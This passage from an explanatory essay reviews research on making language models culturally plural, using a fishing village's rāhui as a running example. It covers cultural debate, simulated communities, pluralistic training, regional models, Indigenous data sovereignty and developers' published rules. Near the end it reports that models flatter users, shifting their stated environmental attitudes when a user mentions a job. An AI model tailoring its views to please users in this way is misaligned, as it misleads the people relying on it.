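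Each agent first answers alone. In the second round, it reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping some differences. Another copy of the model then writes a summary. The test had 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on everyday subjects such as food, festivals and manners.

The researchers measured the share of answers that showed no cultural bias, as judged by eight language models and by a vote among judges with cultural personas. The table shows some results for GPT-4o's answers in English.

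| Judge | Single answer | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 10% | 11% |
| Average of all eight | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Vote among persona judges | 69% | 86% |

The debate probably helped a little, since most judges rated its answers higher, but the judges disagree so much that the size of the effect is unknown. One judge, GPT-4o, accounts for more than 40% of the average gain, and it was judging answers it had written. Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, for budget reasons. They also found that a longer debate can be worse, because in a separate check with a single judge, the share of answers rated unbiased fell from 80% after two rounds to 64% after three.

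They also tried asking in Chinese, which mostly shifted the lean toward East Asia rather than removing it. Without the cultural debate, 38% to 48% of the Chinese answers leaned East Asian, and 8% to 14% still leaned Western.

This test rewards an answer for leaning towards no culture, while WorldView-Bench rewards it for mentioning many. Neither test quite measures what the village needs. In the second round, the agents are instructed to turn culture-specific details into general principles. That suits a question about what to cook for guests, and the final answers did keep dishes such as mansaf and ugali. In an answer about the lagoon, the same instruction could turn a rāhui into a "temporary no-take zone with community buy-in".

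### Simulating people instead of asking them

A ministry could go further and have a model play the role of the villagers. Mills and Sætra (2025), in *Algorithms in the room*, examine this idea for decisions about sustainable development. They distinguish two reasons officials leave a group out. Sometimes officials lack the time or knowledge to consider the group, and would include its views if someone pointed them out. At other times they oppose what the group wants, or cannot afford it.

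A simulation can help in the first situation, though officials who know little about a group are badly placed to notice the model's errors. In the second, more information changes nothing, and the simulation may do harm because officials can cite the simulated views as proof that they considered everyone. Mills and Sætra call this a "façade of inclusiveness", a phrase they borrow from the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Many groups also want to take part in a decision, and even a perfectly accurate simulation of them doesn't let them do that.

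The best argument for simulation is that the alternative is often no consultation at all. Some decisions are urgent, some involve thousands of communities, and many public bodies cannot pay for fieldwork. Mills and Sætra take this argument seriously, and they also describe how under-represented groups can use AI themselves without anyone's permission. A fishing village usually can't hire experts to write reports, as an oil company can, but it could use a chatbot to put its case for a rāhui into the language that a ministry expects.

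That second use seems much easier to defend, because the villagers can correct the text before anyone else reads it. Cost is a weak excuse for not consulting them when the ministry could send someone to the village for a day. A simulation might still help officials prepare questions for that visit.

Tests of such simulations give further reason for caution. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore with those of models simulating the same communities. The simulated people varied less than the real ones. They were closer to adults under 45 than to older people and, in Singapore, closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller ones such as Eurasians.

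Participants also reported their own values and those they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the simulations were closer to the values participants thought were expected than to their own. A simulated village might therefore reproduce what everyone says about the village, including things many villagers privately reject.

### Training for more than one good answer

Instructions have to work against whatever training has already done to the model, so some researchers change the training. They have different goals, for which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these names:

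- **Overton pluralism** means that one answer covers the range of defensible views. The village reads about quotas, catch shares and the rāhui together. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.)
- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model can faithfully take a particular view on request, such as that of the committee that runs a rāhui.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that the views appear across many answers as often as they do in some population.

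In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models for the first goal. Each training question describes a social situation and comes with at least five reference perspectives. The model lists perspectives and then writes a summary. Software matches the list to the references, one to one, so the model cannot get credit twice for the same idea. An answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it covers, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for its format.

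On test questions from the same collection, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.3 out of 100 when the researchers only asked it for several perspectives, and 47.2 after the training. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. On an outside test of social and political questions, scored from 0 to 1, the training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Part of the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 on the first test therefore came from training on similar questions.

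Coverage also depends on how the list was made. A language model generated the original perspectives, and people then reviewed them. If that model did not include a rāhui, training another model on the list would teach it to omit the rāhui too.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied the second goal and found that ordinary training can damage a model's ability to take other views. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for instance one that favours the individual and one that favours the group, so that the models would prefer one side.

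The training soon made the models choose that side almost every time, as intended. As it continued, they also got worse at arguing the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the models also could not recognise which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share were refusals. Extra practice at matching answers to views restored much of the lost ability and left the default preference mostly unchanged. Developers could therefore give a model a default view and keep it useful to people who hold another. The training was deliberately one-sided, though, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial chatbots.

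They also propose letting the developer set a target for how often each view should appear. If the model meets the target exactly, the result is:

probability of an answer = target share of its view × its share among tuned answers with that view

In the earlier worked example, preference tuning cut the share of answers that favour a closure from 5% to about 0.7%. Setting a target of 20% makes each of those answers about 29 times likelier and every other answer about a fifth less likely. Among the answers that favour a closure, the better ones keep their advantage over the worse ones. In the experiments, a practical version of this method improved the model's reward on one value while moving its stance on another closer to the target.

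The method needs someone to choose the 20%, and the mathematics cannot say which baseline it should come from.

For the third goal, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models to match a whole distribution of answers. Across 21 comparisons, the trained models matched the target distributions better than an untuned model in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one, whereas standard tuning made the match much worse. The method would still reproduce any imbalance in the target distribution.

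### Models from Latin America, Singapore and Qatar

Governments and universities have started to build their own models, partly so that their regions don't have to depend on American or Chinese companies. Latin American institutions made Latam-GPT by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Spanish, Portuguese and English text, much of it from the region.

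It is too early to say whether Latam-GPT's answers differ. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of more than 23,000 questions about Latin American culture. When it was published, it had no results for Latam-GPT, though it did have results for PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish.

| Model | Latin American questions, in Spanish | Questions about Spain, in Spanish |
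|---|---|---|
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral Large | 85.4% | 87.6% |

The Chilean model, PatagonIA, did about as well as medium-sized general models, and like them it scored higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. The questions about Spain may have been easier, and PatagonIA might do better on Chile alone. Because the questions were multiple-choice and factual, they could not show whether PatagonIA is more likely than GPT to start an answer about a Chilean fishery from Mapuche practice.

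AI Singapore, a national programme, built SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Yao and colleagues included regional models like it in their simulations. Telling these models which culture and group to represent helped them simulate real people more closely, as it did for general models, but a small random sample of participants still represented the community much better. Fanar was developed in Qatar for Arabic speakers, but Mushtaq and colleagues found that its references were almost as Western as those of the other models, with very slightly more Islamic ones.

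Strong open models adapted to a language other than English are also still scarce, so Zhang and colleagues could include only a few in their comparison. Such regional models may be built on an American model, trained on ratings that reveal little about values, or both. When Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations for preferring one chatbot answer to another, 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Collecting ratings in Chile may therefore teach a model less about Chilean values than its developers hope.

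Still, one global model may not be the right choice everywhere. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average across 91 languages but was not the best in 36 of them. A ministry choosing a model would benefit from testing several in its own language, wherever they come from.

### Knowledge that its holders restrict

More coverage is not better for every kind of knowledge, although all the remedies so far depend on that assumption. Suppose that older fishers in a village know the few nights each year when a species gathers to spawn, and the exact channel where it gathers. If a chatbot learns this, anyone with a boat and a phone can find the fish. They might be gone in a few seasons, even though the chatbot's answer was accurate, local and diverse.

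Other restrictions have nothing to do with scarcity. Some Aboriginal Australian communities, for example, keep certain songs and sites for initiated people or for one gender, and an outsider who publishes them does wrong even if no one loses income.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their communities, lands and knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out what this requires in the CARE principles:

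- **Collective benefit:** the community should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data, and how.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data must be able to show how the use supports the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including future uses.

The principles are a response to an earlier set called FAIR, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR helps people share data, but it doesn't cover who has the right to share it.

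Authority to control is hard to reconcile with how language models learn. Once training has spread a text's influence over billions of numbers, a community cannot easily withdraw the text or attach a condition such as "only for people from Rapa". Retrieval fits better, because the community can hold the documents itself, delete any of them at any time, and decide which chatbots may use them.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows that a community can build useful technology while keeping control of its data. It gathered recordings from Māori speakers to build speech recognition for their language, and it licenses the data on terms that require Māori to benefit. Speech recognition is a much narrower product than a general chatbot, but the community decided what went into it.

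Someone still has to speak for the community, whose members may disagree about what to share. Much Indigenous knowledge has also already been published, often by visitors who didn't ask permission, and a developer who trains on the whole web will collect it. Azin and colleagues worked with Inuit partners from the start, which is slow but lets the people who hold the knowledge refuse to share it.

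This also affects how researchers should interpret their own tests. If a model answers that "people on the island can tell you when the lagoon opens", every diversity score described so far would count the missing information as a gap, even though the answer might be the best one available.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers decide in advance how plural a model should be, and two of the largest publish their rules. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should take an objective point of view by default. Where a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those backed by reliable sources, and explain where the evidence is strong or weak. It should not give fringe opinions undue weight or steer the user towards an agenda.

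The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a similar aim. Under it, Claude should be even-handed, give balanced information on contested questions, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on the most heated political issues. It should also say plainly what the evidence shows and avoid false balance. As part of pluralism, Claude should be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

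Both sets of rules are sensible about climate science and vaccines but less clear about the lagoon. There are few "reliable sources" on a rāhui if the term means journals, but many if it includes the people who run one. The rules leave that interpretation to the model.

### The price of more perspectives

Stereotyping is the most common drawback, because the quickest way to add a tradition to an answer is to add its best-known features. In the cultural debate, for example, one woman in Nairobi represents Africa. Yao and colleagues found that values differed nearly as much between demographic groups within a culture as between cultures (0.306 and 0.354 on their measure). An answer with one paragraph for each culture leaves out the differences within cultures.

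Including more perspectives also makes answers longer and takes more computing. The debate needs the model to write ten answers and a summary for every question. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for not repeating, their model's answers kept getting longer, since a longer list is more likely to match another reference. Long answers are harder to read, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out, so the village might stop reading before it reaches the rāhui. The paper also points out that adding one group's perspective may make another group approve of the answer less.

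A model that adapts well to its users can also produce answers that flatter them. Steering a model towards a view on request is useful, but Kunkel and colleagues found that models expressed different environmental attitudes when a user merely mentioned a job. One safeguard would be to give every user the same options and adapt only the language and practical detail.

Critics of plural answers worry most about accuracy, and the evidence here is more encouraging. *Spectrum Tuning* kept about as much of its probability on valid answers as standard tuning did. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the trained models higher average marks for qualities that included factuality, though the questions were mostly about social situations, where an answer has few facts to get wrong. A reward for covering more views doesn't by itself distinguish neglected views from false ones, so *Pluralistic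 Alignment in Large Language Models* requires someone to establish that a view is relevant or defensible before a model gets credit for including it. For the rāhui, establishing this would require both fish counts and the judgement of people who have run one.
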